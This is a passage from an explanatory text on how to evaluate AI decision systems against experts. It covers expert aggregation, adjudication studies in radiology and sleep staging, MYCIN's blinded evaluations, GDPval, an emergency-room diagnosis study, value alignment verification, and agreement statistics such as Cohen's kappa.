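Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine specialists estimated how much invasive species had cost the American Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight. The weighted and unweighted combinations of their judgements gave similar middle estimates. But the unweighted combination's ranges were 34% wider on average, and its calibration score was 0.04, compared with 0.93 for the weighted one.

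Poor calibration is common. Of some 320 experts in 33 studies, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. When Colson and Cooke used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, weighting the experts beat averaging them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The version of the method analysts use most gave all the weight to one expert in 13 studies.

Critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it, and they expect little gain over weighting experts equally. Cooke, who wrote or co-wrote much of the evidence in favour of performance weights, replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that one such critique had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe the question as still in dispute.

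Hanea and Nane say that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate, and that performance weights help more with the range around it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found the same pattern in forecasts. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result improved on a plain average of the experts' middle numbers by 29%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 43%. Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them, which any panel can do without seed questions.

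The model has a more basic limit when used to set an expert standard, because it can only score beliefs about facts. Being well calibrated gives a specialist no extra authority over the values that go into a decision threshold. A doctor can also be good at stating ranges but poor at choosing treatments, or the reverse.

### Averages, votes and discussion

Averaging suits probabilities, but it works badly for decisions. If one surgeon would operate and another would not, their decisions have no meaningful average. Thresholds can be averaged, but the result depends on the method. Suppose three doctors would give antibiotics when the chance of infection exceeds 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. The mean of these thresholds is 11.7%. If the analyst instead averages the ratios of harm to benefit that the thresholds imply, and converts the result back to a threshold, it is 12.1%. A patient with a 12%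 chance of infection would get antibiotics under the first method but not the second.

With two options and an odd number of experts, a majority vote always gives an answer, but it discards the experts' reasons, which is a problem when one expert has noticed something the others missed.

In the Delphi method, experts give their answers and reasons separately, a facilitator summarises them for the group, and everyone may then revise their answers. This repeats for several rounds. The method suits a small number of broad questions, such as what a hospital's threshold should be, but the facilitator has considerable power over which arguments the group sees. Adjudication applies the same idea to individual cases. The experts discuss only the cases they disagree about and try to settle each one.

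#### Reading chest X-rays

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues at Google compared several of these methods on 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. They divided nine American radiologists into two groups, and three radiologists from each group read each image for six kinds of abnormality. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing.

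The researchers had no scans or later diagnoses to check the answers against, so they measured how well the two panels agreed with each other. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
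| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Panels agreed better than individuals in nearly every comparison, but the best method depended on why people had disagreed. Radiologists mostly disagreed about fractures because some had missed a faint one, and they accepted it when a colleague pointed it out. In the panel that Duggan and colleagues traced in detail, every disputed fracture was eventually marked as present. Counting a fracture if any one reader saw it worked equally well and needed no discussion.

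Fluid in the lungs was harder because the readers saw the same faint haze but disagreed about how much was enough to count. Discussion helped more than voting, although agreement stayed low. A clearer definition of how much fluid counts would probably help more. For nodules, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than with a majority vote, because one panel became more willing to answer "maybe".

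Two panels can agree on a wrong answer, or discuss the same image and reach opposite conclusions, as happened with one possible collapsed lung. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, recommends reporting a system's "agreement" with experts' readings, rather than its "accuracy", when those readings are not an accepted reference standard.

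A more accurate test can sometimes settle the facts. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT scans to establish what was wrong with each patient. They then judged whether each abnormality was reasonably visible on the ordinary X-ray, which was all the AI system had. This keeps the standard fair, because even a competent reader cannot report what the X-ray does not show.

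#### Classifying sleep

Experts sometimes still disagree after discussing a case. For *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) recruited 36 sleep technologists to classify recordings of 12 patients. The recordings included an EEG, which shows the brain's electrical activity. Panels of three assigned each 30-second segment to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep.

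The researchers first held the discussions in person, but the experts joked about each other's grading styles and deferred to dominant colleagues. In the full study, the experts therefore worked online under pseudonyms. They took turns reviewing each disputed segment, and had to cite a rule from the classification guidelines and say how far the recording met its conditions.

The panels disagreed about 4,543 of the 10,349 segments (44%). After three rounds, 1,667 were still in dispute, or 37% of the disagreements and 16% of all segments. The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about whether a particular pattern was present, especially slow brain waves. Panels with mixed levels of experience disagreed more at the start and settled fewer of their disputes.

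Experts who set their signal filters differently were more likely to disagree, because the same night's recording looked different on their screens. A tester can remove this cause of disagreement by having every expert use the same filter settings.

Adjudication also significantly reduced the share of sleep classified as REM, which doctors look at when they assess sleep apnoea and several brain diseases. The technologists trusted the revised results more than their own first attempts, but this is only mild evidence for adjudication, because people tend to trust conclusions they helped to reach.

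### Looking for one best expert

A hospital might avoid the trouble of a panel by copying its best doctor. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined this approach in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each rated the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings.

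On the Glasgow data, agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran the models on 2,600 records from an outside database, half from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the hour before a patient died. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. Fleiss' kappa was 0.267 for the patients who died and 0.174 for those who were discharged. A hospital that bought one of these systems would get quite different advice depending on which consultant had supplied the ratings.

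Sylolypavan and colleagues looked for a best expert by testing whether the models that reproduced their own consultant's ratings well also did well on the outside records. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea of a "super expert". The most predictable consultant's model reproduced 77% of that consultant's ratings but classified only 38% of the outside records correctly. The best model on the outside records classified 50% correctly.

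A majority vote of all 11 consultants produced a model that got 25% right. Limiting the vote to the three most predictable consultants raised the figure to 44%. The researchers recommend checking whether a model can learn an expert's ratings before including them.

That advice needs caution, because a consultant who looked only at blood pressure would be very predictable but a poor doctor. The scoring was also crude. It counted A as correct for every patient about to leave and E as correct for every patient about to die, so a program that gave everyone an A would have scored 50%, as good as the best of the 11. The study could not test seniority directly because the consultants were anonymous. The disagreement between the models is firmer evidence than the ranking, and it is enough to show that relying on one untested doctor is risky.

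### When to accept more than one answer

Forcing experts to agree can hide that a case has several reasonable answers. One of the sleep technologists said that "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such. For such cases, the tester records a set of acceptable decisions and marks the system wrong only if its decision is outside the set.

Accepting every answer when experts disagree would be too lenient. If two of three radiologists overlook a broken rib, "no fracture" is still not an acceptable reading. It is reasonable to accept differing answers only if the experts still disagree after seeing the same information and each other's reasons, and each side considers the other's choice competent. English negligence law has a similar rule. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Courts later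 added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

Some remaining disagreements are between schools of thought, where the evidence doesn't yet favour either side. Others reflect local practice. A rural doctor hours from the nearest scanner may rightly treat a patient whom a city doctor would scan first, and doctors at a hospital with many resistant bacteria may rightly choose a different antibiotic from doctors elsewhere. These doctors face different options or different probabilities, so they aren't really disagreeing. The tester should include the local facts in the case, after which there may be only one good answer.

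Experts may also agree on every fact but weigh the results differently, like the specialists who treat at 5% and at 20%. More discussion may show each of them why the other chose that number, but they may still disagree. Someone then has to decide whose values to use.

### Who settles the values

One proposal is to use the norms of the profession. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than simply the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They point out that expected utility theory provides no way to determine which preferences are acceptable, and that people may hold values that cannot be ranked on a single scale.

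Medicine offers some support for this argument. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, and a system built to satisfy her would prescribe them. A good doctor would refuse, because the drug will not help and its overuse breeds resistance that harms other people. A tester can also apply professional norms when a patient is unconscious and nobody knows what she would have wanted.

The argument for letting patients decide is that they live with the results. A radiologist does not learn from her training how much a false alarm in breast screening should matter to the woman being screened. Professional norms can also protect the professionals, as when a doctor treats at 5% to avoid a complaint. The UK Supreme Court changed the law in patients' favour in 2015, when it held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the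 patient's position would think significant, even if doctors would not normally mention it.

A defender of role norms can accept all this, since respecting an informed patient's choice is itself a norm of modern medicine. She can also point out that patients' stated values often change with the interviewer's method, but a doctor's guess at what the patient wants adds another source of error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the norms, not just the profession. This matters most when the risk falls on people who never chose it, such as pedestrians near a driverless car. It is also hard, as the British government found when it asked the public to define careful and competent driving.

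For most medical decisions, experts can estimate how likely the disease is and how often each benefit and harm occurs. The patient can decide how much those outcomes matter when they mainly affect her, and the hospital or a regulator can set limits when they affect others.

The panel may need more than one reference answer for the same case when patients weigh side effects differently. At a 15% chance of infection, a typical patient with a 10% treatment threshold should get antibiotics. A patient who considers the side effects twice as bad has a threshold of about 18%, so she should not get antibiotics.

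## Building a fair comparison between system and experts

After choosing the experts, a tester has to decide which cases they will judge, what information everybody gets, and whether the judges may know which answers came from the system. MYCIN's developers worked through these choices in three studies during the 1970s, and the first two gave a score that nobody knew how to interpret.

### The three MYCIN evaluations

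By 1973, the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, revising its rules whenever a problem appeared. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford then reviewed its advice on 15 cases. Each doctor ran one case through the program himself and read printouts of the other 14. The approval rating was just under 75%.

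The developers were disappointed because they wanted approval in at least 90% of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But they did not know what approval rate a human specialist would have received. The judges complained that they couldn't get a clear sense of the patients from a printout, and they seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a colleague.

For the next study, the team recruited ten judges, half of them from outside Stanford. It sent them copies of 15 patients' charts that ended at the moment of the treatment decision. One judge objected, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge." Some took more than a year to return their forms, although the team paid them a small fee. The judges still knew that the advice came from a computer. MYCIN's rules had improved considerably since the earlier study, but its approval rating was again about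 75%.

Either the program had stopped improving or 75% was close to the most that anyone could get from judges who disagreed with each other. To find out, the team had to put human specialists through the same test. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe how they did it, this time with meningitis:

1. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. He could include no more than three viral cases, and needed at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.
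2. The team wrote a detailed summary of each case that stopped before treatment began, and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.
3. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could use textbooks and had no time limit.
4. The team added the treatment that each patient had actually received. This made ten prescriptions per case, which they put in a standard format and a random order.
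5. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, wrote their own prescription for each case. They then marked each of the ten as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know that one prescriber was a program.

Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge on each case:

| Prescriber | Rated acceptable | Cases where most judges accepted it | Cases where it missed a treatable infection |
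|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% would have looked worse than its earlier 75% on its own, but it was the highest of the ten scores once the human experts were included. The human baseline therefore did more than blinding to change how MYCIN looked. We can't tell from these studies how much the earlier judges had marked the program down for being a computer, because the disease, the cases and the judges changed along with the blinding.

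A score based on later facts would reward overprescribing like that of the doctors who treated these patients. They never missed a treatable infection, but they often managed this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

#### What ten cases can show

The faculty specialists received higher ratings (55.5% on average) than the resident, who received higher ratings than the student. This is good evidence that the test measured skill and that MYCIN was not far behind the specialists on cases like these.

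The ratings are weak evidence that MYCIN was better than the specialists. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, so two changed ratings would have produced a tie. The 80 ratings also aren't independent, because eight judges rated the same ten prescriptions. Most judges accepted MYCIN's choice in 7 of the 10 cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around that 70% would run from about 35% to 93%.

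Ten cases reveal even less about rare, serious errors. A program that misses a treatable infection in one case out of five has an 11% chance of missing none in ten cases.

The cases were deliberately hard, so 65% is not an estimate of how MYCIN would have done with the hospital's usual meningitis patients. Yu and colleagues expected the judges to agree more on routine cases. They kept the number of cases small because each judge already had to analyse ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions, and they had learned from the previous study not to give judges too much to do.

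### The design steps and the biases they prevent

Someone who did not build the system should choose the cases, or draw them at random. A developer who picks them may favour the kind that her system handles well, often without meaning to. The hundred cases that the MYCIN team had used to correct the program's rules would have been an especially bad test. If a system does much better on its developer's cases than on a new hospital's, biased selection is a likely reason. Random sampling turns up few examples of rare but dangerous conditions, so a tester can add extra cases of those, as long as she reports them separately.

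The summary of each case has to stop at the moment of decision. Otherwise hindsight can bias the judges, as it did the Dutch supervisors who marked trainees down when the patient did badly. The system can also benefit from later information if its input includes a discharge note that names the disease, or if the case was in its training data. If training exposure helped, the system would score lower on cases published after its training data ended. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) looked for this drop using diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's o1-preview model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but the result doesn't rule out a modest effect of memorisation.

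Information parity also means that the experts shouldn't see more than the system does. If a doctor disagrees with the system because she examined the patient and noticed how ill he looked, we can't tell from their disagreement who reasoned better from the chart. But a hospital deciding whether to use the system wants to know how it compares, working from the chart, with a doctor who can also examine the patient. A test with information parity can't show that, so the tester has to decide which comparison to make before collecting any answers.

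People who do this work should answer the same cases as the system, and the same judges should mark both sets of answers at the same time. Without human answers for comparison, a score like MYCIN's 75% might be excellent or poor. Borrowing human scores from an older study only partly solves this. In one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases about how to manage a patient, and its median score was 89%. Doctors using their ordinary reference materials had a median of 34%, but their scores came from an earlier study, and the two physicians who marked the model's answers did not mark the doctors' answers alongside them. More generous marking could explain part of the 55-point gap, but probably not all of it.

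Putting all the answers in one format prevents judges from rewarding length or polish and makes it harder for them to guess who wrote what. If scores change when only the layout changes, the judges were responding to the layout. But reformatting can change an answer's meaning, so someone should compare the new versions with the originals.

Blinding keeps judges' opinions about computers, whether hostile or admiring, from affecting their evaluations. A judge who knows where the advice came from tends to comment on its source, as the MYCIN judge did when he said that one would have to see the patient. Even with the names removed, style can reveal which answers came from the system, so the tester should ask the judges to guess.

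Finally, the people who built the system should not sit on the panel, and preferably neither should their close colleagues. The Stanford doctors who judged MYCIN in the first study worked where it was developed. Doctors in other regions had different prescribing habits and met different patterns of drug resistance, so they might not have shared the Stanford doctors' approval. A panel with both insiders and outsiders, like the one in the second study, lets the tester check whether the insiders give higher marks.

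### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies much of the MYCIN design to office work. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents, and has published 220 of them. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience and based each task on real work that takes an expert about seven hours on average. A typical task is to produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, with the necessary files provided.

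In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. The person who wrote the task produced the human work. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. One comparison took a grader more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader.

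The best model in the 2025 results was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The model was further from matching the professionals than this figure suggests, because ties count in its favour and an equally good model would score more than 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons ties, an equally good model would win 45% and tie 10%, for a total of 55%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore shows the win rate separately from the figure that includes ties.

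Newer models have scored much higher. LLM Reference's *GDPval* page lists OpenAI's own launch figure of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. If that figure combines wins and ties, as the 2025 one does, graders preferred the professional's work in about 15% of comparisons. The page doesn't record who did the evaluation or how the model was set up, so the figure deserves less confidence than the 2025 results.

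Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models on the 220 published tasks through blind comparisons of their work, using Elo ratings as in chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1890. These ratings show how often one model's work beats another's, but without a human baseline, they don't show whether either model's work would satisfy a professional.

#### Weaknesses in the comparison

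The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so an experienced grader may have recognised some of the models.

Appearance also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by looking at images of the finished pages, it stopped producing the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks, compared with 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so layout may not fully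 explain the difference.

GDPval was right to let graders consider layout, because good layout is part of the job when the job is to make slides. In a test of decisions, considering layout would bias the grades. If a financial adviser recommends the wrong pension, a professional-looking report doesn't make the advice any better.

It is harder to judge whether the models and the experts have the same information. The models get everything in the request and the attached files, but the professional who wrote the task may remember things about the original job that she forgot to write down. But the models don't have to find out what the client wants, which takes up much of a real professional's time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse when the request gave less context.

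GDPval also compares models with only one professional's work per task. The MYCIN study had nine human prescriptions for every case, so readers could see that even good specialists often failed to satisfy the judges. If GDPval had compared a second lawyer's brief with the first lawyer's, we would know how much of a model's score of 47.6% or 84.9% reflects ordinary differences between competent people. OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it organised the test while selling several of the models in it, although a competitor's model got the best result in 2025.

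### Second opinions in an emergency room

The comparison that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026 is closer to the MYCIN design. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes most of the method. Rather than choosing interesting cases, they randomly selected 80 patients from those who came to a Boston hospital's emergency room over two weeks and were then admitted. The published results cover 76 of them.

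The researchers used each patient's record as it stood at three points. At triage, it contained little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the nurse's notes and the first vital signs. After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also contained the doctor's findings and reasoning and any test results. At admission, it included the notes of the team taking over. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o models and two experienced internal medicine doctors each received the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

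The models and the doctors wrote their lists differently, so the researchers used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism, and produce a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of the new lists with the originals and found one error. Two other doctors then scored every list from 0 to 5 for how close it came to the patient's final diagnosis. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

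| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points. At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly, and the better doctor diagnosed 42. At admission, o1 got two more patients right than that doctor did. By then, the notes given to o1 and the doctors included other doctors' suspected diagnoses, which may partly explain why the scores converged.

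Brodeur and colleagues asked the graders to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. The researchers concluded that the blinding had worked, and for most lists it clearly had. But if these are percentages of all the lists, as they appear to be, the first of the two guessed on 16.4% and was right more than nine times out of ten. That grader seems to have had a reliable way of recognising some of the lists.

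According to the preprint, both graders were among the study's authors and had also decided each patient's final diagnosis. They had not built o1, but judges from outside the study would have been more convincing. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their differences.

#### Criticisms of the study

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from the newsletter You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the study tested two internists and no emergency doctors, though many headlines reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Internists seldom see patients at triage. The two did worst compared with o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors usually handle, and about as well as o1 at admission, where internists take over. Two people are also a small human baseline for any specialty.

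Panthagani's more serious objection is to the scoring. An emergency doctor's main job at triage is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill him soon. If he has chest pain, she should put a heart attack high on her list even when heartburn is more likely. The list has room for only five diagnoses, so if she covers the dangerous possibilities, she may leave out the harmless one that turns out to be correct. She would then get a lower score for a rational choice. The MYCIN team preferred expert judgement to later facts because of this problem, but this comparison used the later facts. Panthagani suggests measuring how often the system misses a deadly diagnosis.

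Brodeur and colleagues did measure something similar in another experiment, with simulated patients. In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the doctors or an older model, GPT-4, listed. They also concede in the published paper that emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, where to send the patient, and immediate treatment. A list of diagnoses does not show what a system would do next. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good.

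The study's strengths are that the patients were a random sample and nobody had tidied their records for the test. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes study co-author Adam Rodman as saying his main conclusion is that the model works with messy emergency-room data. The results support a narrower claim than the headlines made. Given the same notes, o1 named the eventual diagnosis more often than two internists early in the visit, and about as often as the better of the two at admission. The published paper omits the preprint's description of this performance as "superhuman". OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the study also provides little evidence of what current models can do.

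### Choosing cases that separate good policies from bad ones

A random sample shows how often a system is right about typical patients, but most of those patients may be easy to decide. Suppose a hospital wants antibiotics for anyone with more than a 10% chance of infection, but a system recommends them only above 25%. If only one patient in twenty falls between those thresholds, the system will agree with the hospital's standard 95% of the time and still be wrong about every patient in that range.

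Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out how to pick a few cases that would expose such a system. They compare the idea to a driving test, in which an examiner uses a few well-chosen situations to decide whether someone can drive. They call a robot aligned with a person if its policy, or how it acts in every situation, is the best possible one by that person's values. Their looser definition lets the policy fall short of the best by up to a fixed amount.

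Their proofs assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses the action that is best by its own values, and that those values are a weighted sum of features the tester knows. A feature is any measurable aspect of a situation. The robot's values can then differ from the person's only in the weights.

The antibiotic decision fits this pattern, with the benefit B and the harm H as the weights. Each answer that a system gives puts a limit on the ratio of H to B:

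| Test case | Correct answer | What a correct answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of infection | Treat | H / B is below 0.43 |
| 11% chance of infection | Treat | H / B is below 0.124 |
| 9% chance of infection | Do not treat | H / B is above 0.099 |

The hospital's 10% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 1/9, or 0.111. A system that gets the last two cases right must have a threshold between 9% and 11%, which determines its answers for every patient outside that range. The 30% case therefore adds no information, and neither would a thousand patients at 1% or 60%. The system that waits until 25% would pass the 30% case and fail the 11% one.

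With more features, the same method gives more inequalities. For every situation s, with a best action a and a worse action b, the robot's weights w must satisfy:

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Here Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot can expect over time if it starts with action a and then follows the best policy. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Together, the inequalities enclose a flat-sided region of acceptable weights, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. A tester needs only the inequalities that form the region's sides, since the others follow from them.

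The sign has to be "greater than" rather than "greater than or equal to" to exclude systems that put no weight on either benefit or harm. Such a system has no reason to prefer any action, and if it flips a coin each time, it has a one in four chance of passing the two-case test. Asking which option it prefers, and allowing "neither" as an answer, would reveal this indifference. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is possible when the tester can ask about the robot's values or preferences, but impossible when she can only watch what it does. A system that makes one bad choice in a thousand would probably pass any short test of its actions. Language models often vary their answers to the same question, so a tester should at least repeat each case several times.

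The assumption of known features is harder to satisfy. If the system also lowers its threshold for patients who ask for antibiotics, testing it with two patients who don't ask won't reveal this, and a tester who hasn't thought of the possibility has no reason to include a patient who asks. Nobody has a complete list of the features that influence a language model's advice. Brown and colleagues tested their methods in simple grid worlds and a simulated driving task, where the designers had defined the features.

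Errors about probability can also cancel out errors about values. A system that usually doubles the true probability and treats above a 20% threshold would estimate 11% as 22% and treat, and estimate 9% as 18% and not treat. It would pass both cases, but it would wrongly leave patients untreated at 15% whenever its estimates were accurate.

Borderline cases are therefore most useful alongside a random sample, with the two sets scored separately. They also work only if the hospital has already set its threshold, because without one the most revealing test case has no correct answer.

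## Measuring agreement and deciding how much is enough

After the experts have judged the cases, a tester has to turn hundreds of answers into a verdict on the system. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two people, or a person and a system, give the same answer. However, percent agreement can be high even when one of the two has not looked at the cases.

### Percent agreement and kappa

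Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives an invented example in which four observers answer yes or no to the same 100 cases. Observer A says yes to 20 of them. The other three compare with A as follows:

| Observer | Both say yes | Both say no | Agreement with A | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.375 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| D | 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |

C agrees with A as often as B does, but only because C says no to everything. D's answers are unrelated to A's but still match them in 68 cases.

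Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

Kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of cases in which the two agree, and e is the share in which they would agree if each said yes at the same rate as now but independently of the other. A and B both say yes 20% of the time, so e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. They agree in 80% of cases, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

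Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On one common scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Bland treats such scales only as a guide, because how much agreement is enough depends on what people will use the answers for. Estimates of kappa are also imprecise in small samples. When researchers asked 94 schoolchildren twice whether they had ever smoked, kappa was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.93.

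#### When nearly every case has the same answer

Kappa can be low even when two judges are good and agree about most cases. Suppose two doctors each give the right answer about infection for 95% of patients, and make their mistakes independently. They agree about 90.5% of patients however common the infection is, but kappa changes a great deal:

| Patients infected | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
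|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

The low kappa in the last row partly reflects how unreliable the doctors' yes answers are when only 1% of patients are infected. Only about one in six of each doctor's yes answers is correct, and the two doctors mostly raise false alarms about different people. The table also shows that a kappa from one hospital can't be compared with a kappa from another where the disease is more common. A tester who adds extra cases of a rare disease, which is otherwise good practice, will usually measure a higher kappa than the same doctors would get on ordinary patients.

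*Statistical Inference for G-indices of Agreement* (Bonett, 2022) recommends replacing kappa with the G-index. With two possible answers, the G-index is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it would be 0.81 in all three rows. However, Observer C, who says no to everything, would get a G-index of 0.6. Reporting the agreement on yes answers separately is safer. A and B gave 40 yes answers between them, and the other observer also said yes for 20 of those, or 50%. For A and C, the figure is zero.

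#### Weighted kappa

On a scale with several steps, some disagreements are larger than others. The Glasgow consultants who rated intensive-care patients from A to E disagreed much more seriously when one said A and the other said E than when they said A and B. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, using one of two usual sets of weights. For two answers that are d steps apart on a scale with K steps:

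Linear weight = 1 − d / (K − 1)

Quadratic weight = 1 − (d / (K − 1))²

On a five-step scale, answers one step apart get 0.75 credit with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic ones. Answers at opposite ends get none. The tester replaces p and e in the kappa formula with the average credit given and the average credit expected by chance. Researchers should report which weights they used, because quadratic weights give near misses much more credit.

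#### Comparing one person with a panel

To compare a system with several experts, testers often reduce the experts' answers to a majority vote and then calculate kappa. Vanbelle and Albert (2008), in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*, object that a vote hides how strong the majority was, since 60% and 90% support produce the same answer. A vote also gives no answer for cases without a majority.

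The way we handle questions that divide the experts can change both the agreement scores and the rankings. In Vanbelle and Albert's data, 39 trainee general practitioners in Liège took a 34-question test of clinical judgement that 11 experts had also answered. The experts had no single most common answer on 2 questions, and no answer had the support of half the experts on 12. Dropping the 2 questions gave the trainees an average weighted kappa of 0.49, while dropping the 12 gave 0.66. One trainee ranked 10th by the first method and 20th by the second. Vanbelle and Albert propose a version of kappa that keeps every question by comparing each person with the full spread of the experts' answers. It gave an average of 0.61 and ranked the same trainee 16th.

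### How well MYCIN's judges agreed

The eight specialists who judged MYCIN and nine human prescribers each rated the same 100 prescriptions. In 1979, Reed Letsinger, a Stanford graduate student, analyzed these ratings to see how much the judges had agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that, on average, two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time.

This figure is close to what chance would produce. The results that Yu and colleagues published add up to 428 acceptable ratings out of 800, or 53.5%. If every judge approved prescriptions at that rate and ignored their content, two judges would agree 0.535² + 0.465² of the time, or 50.2%. Kappa is therefore:

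(0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.18

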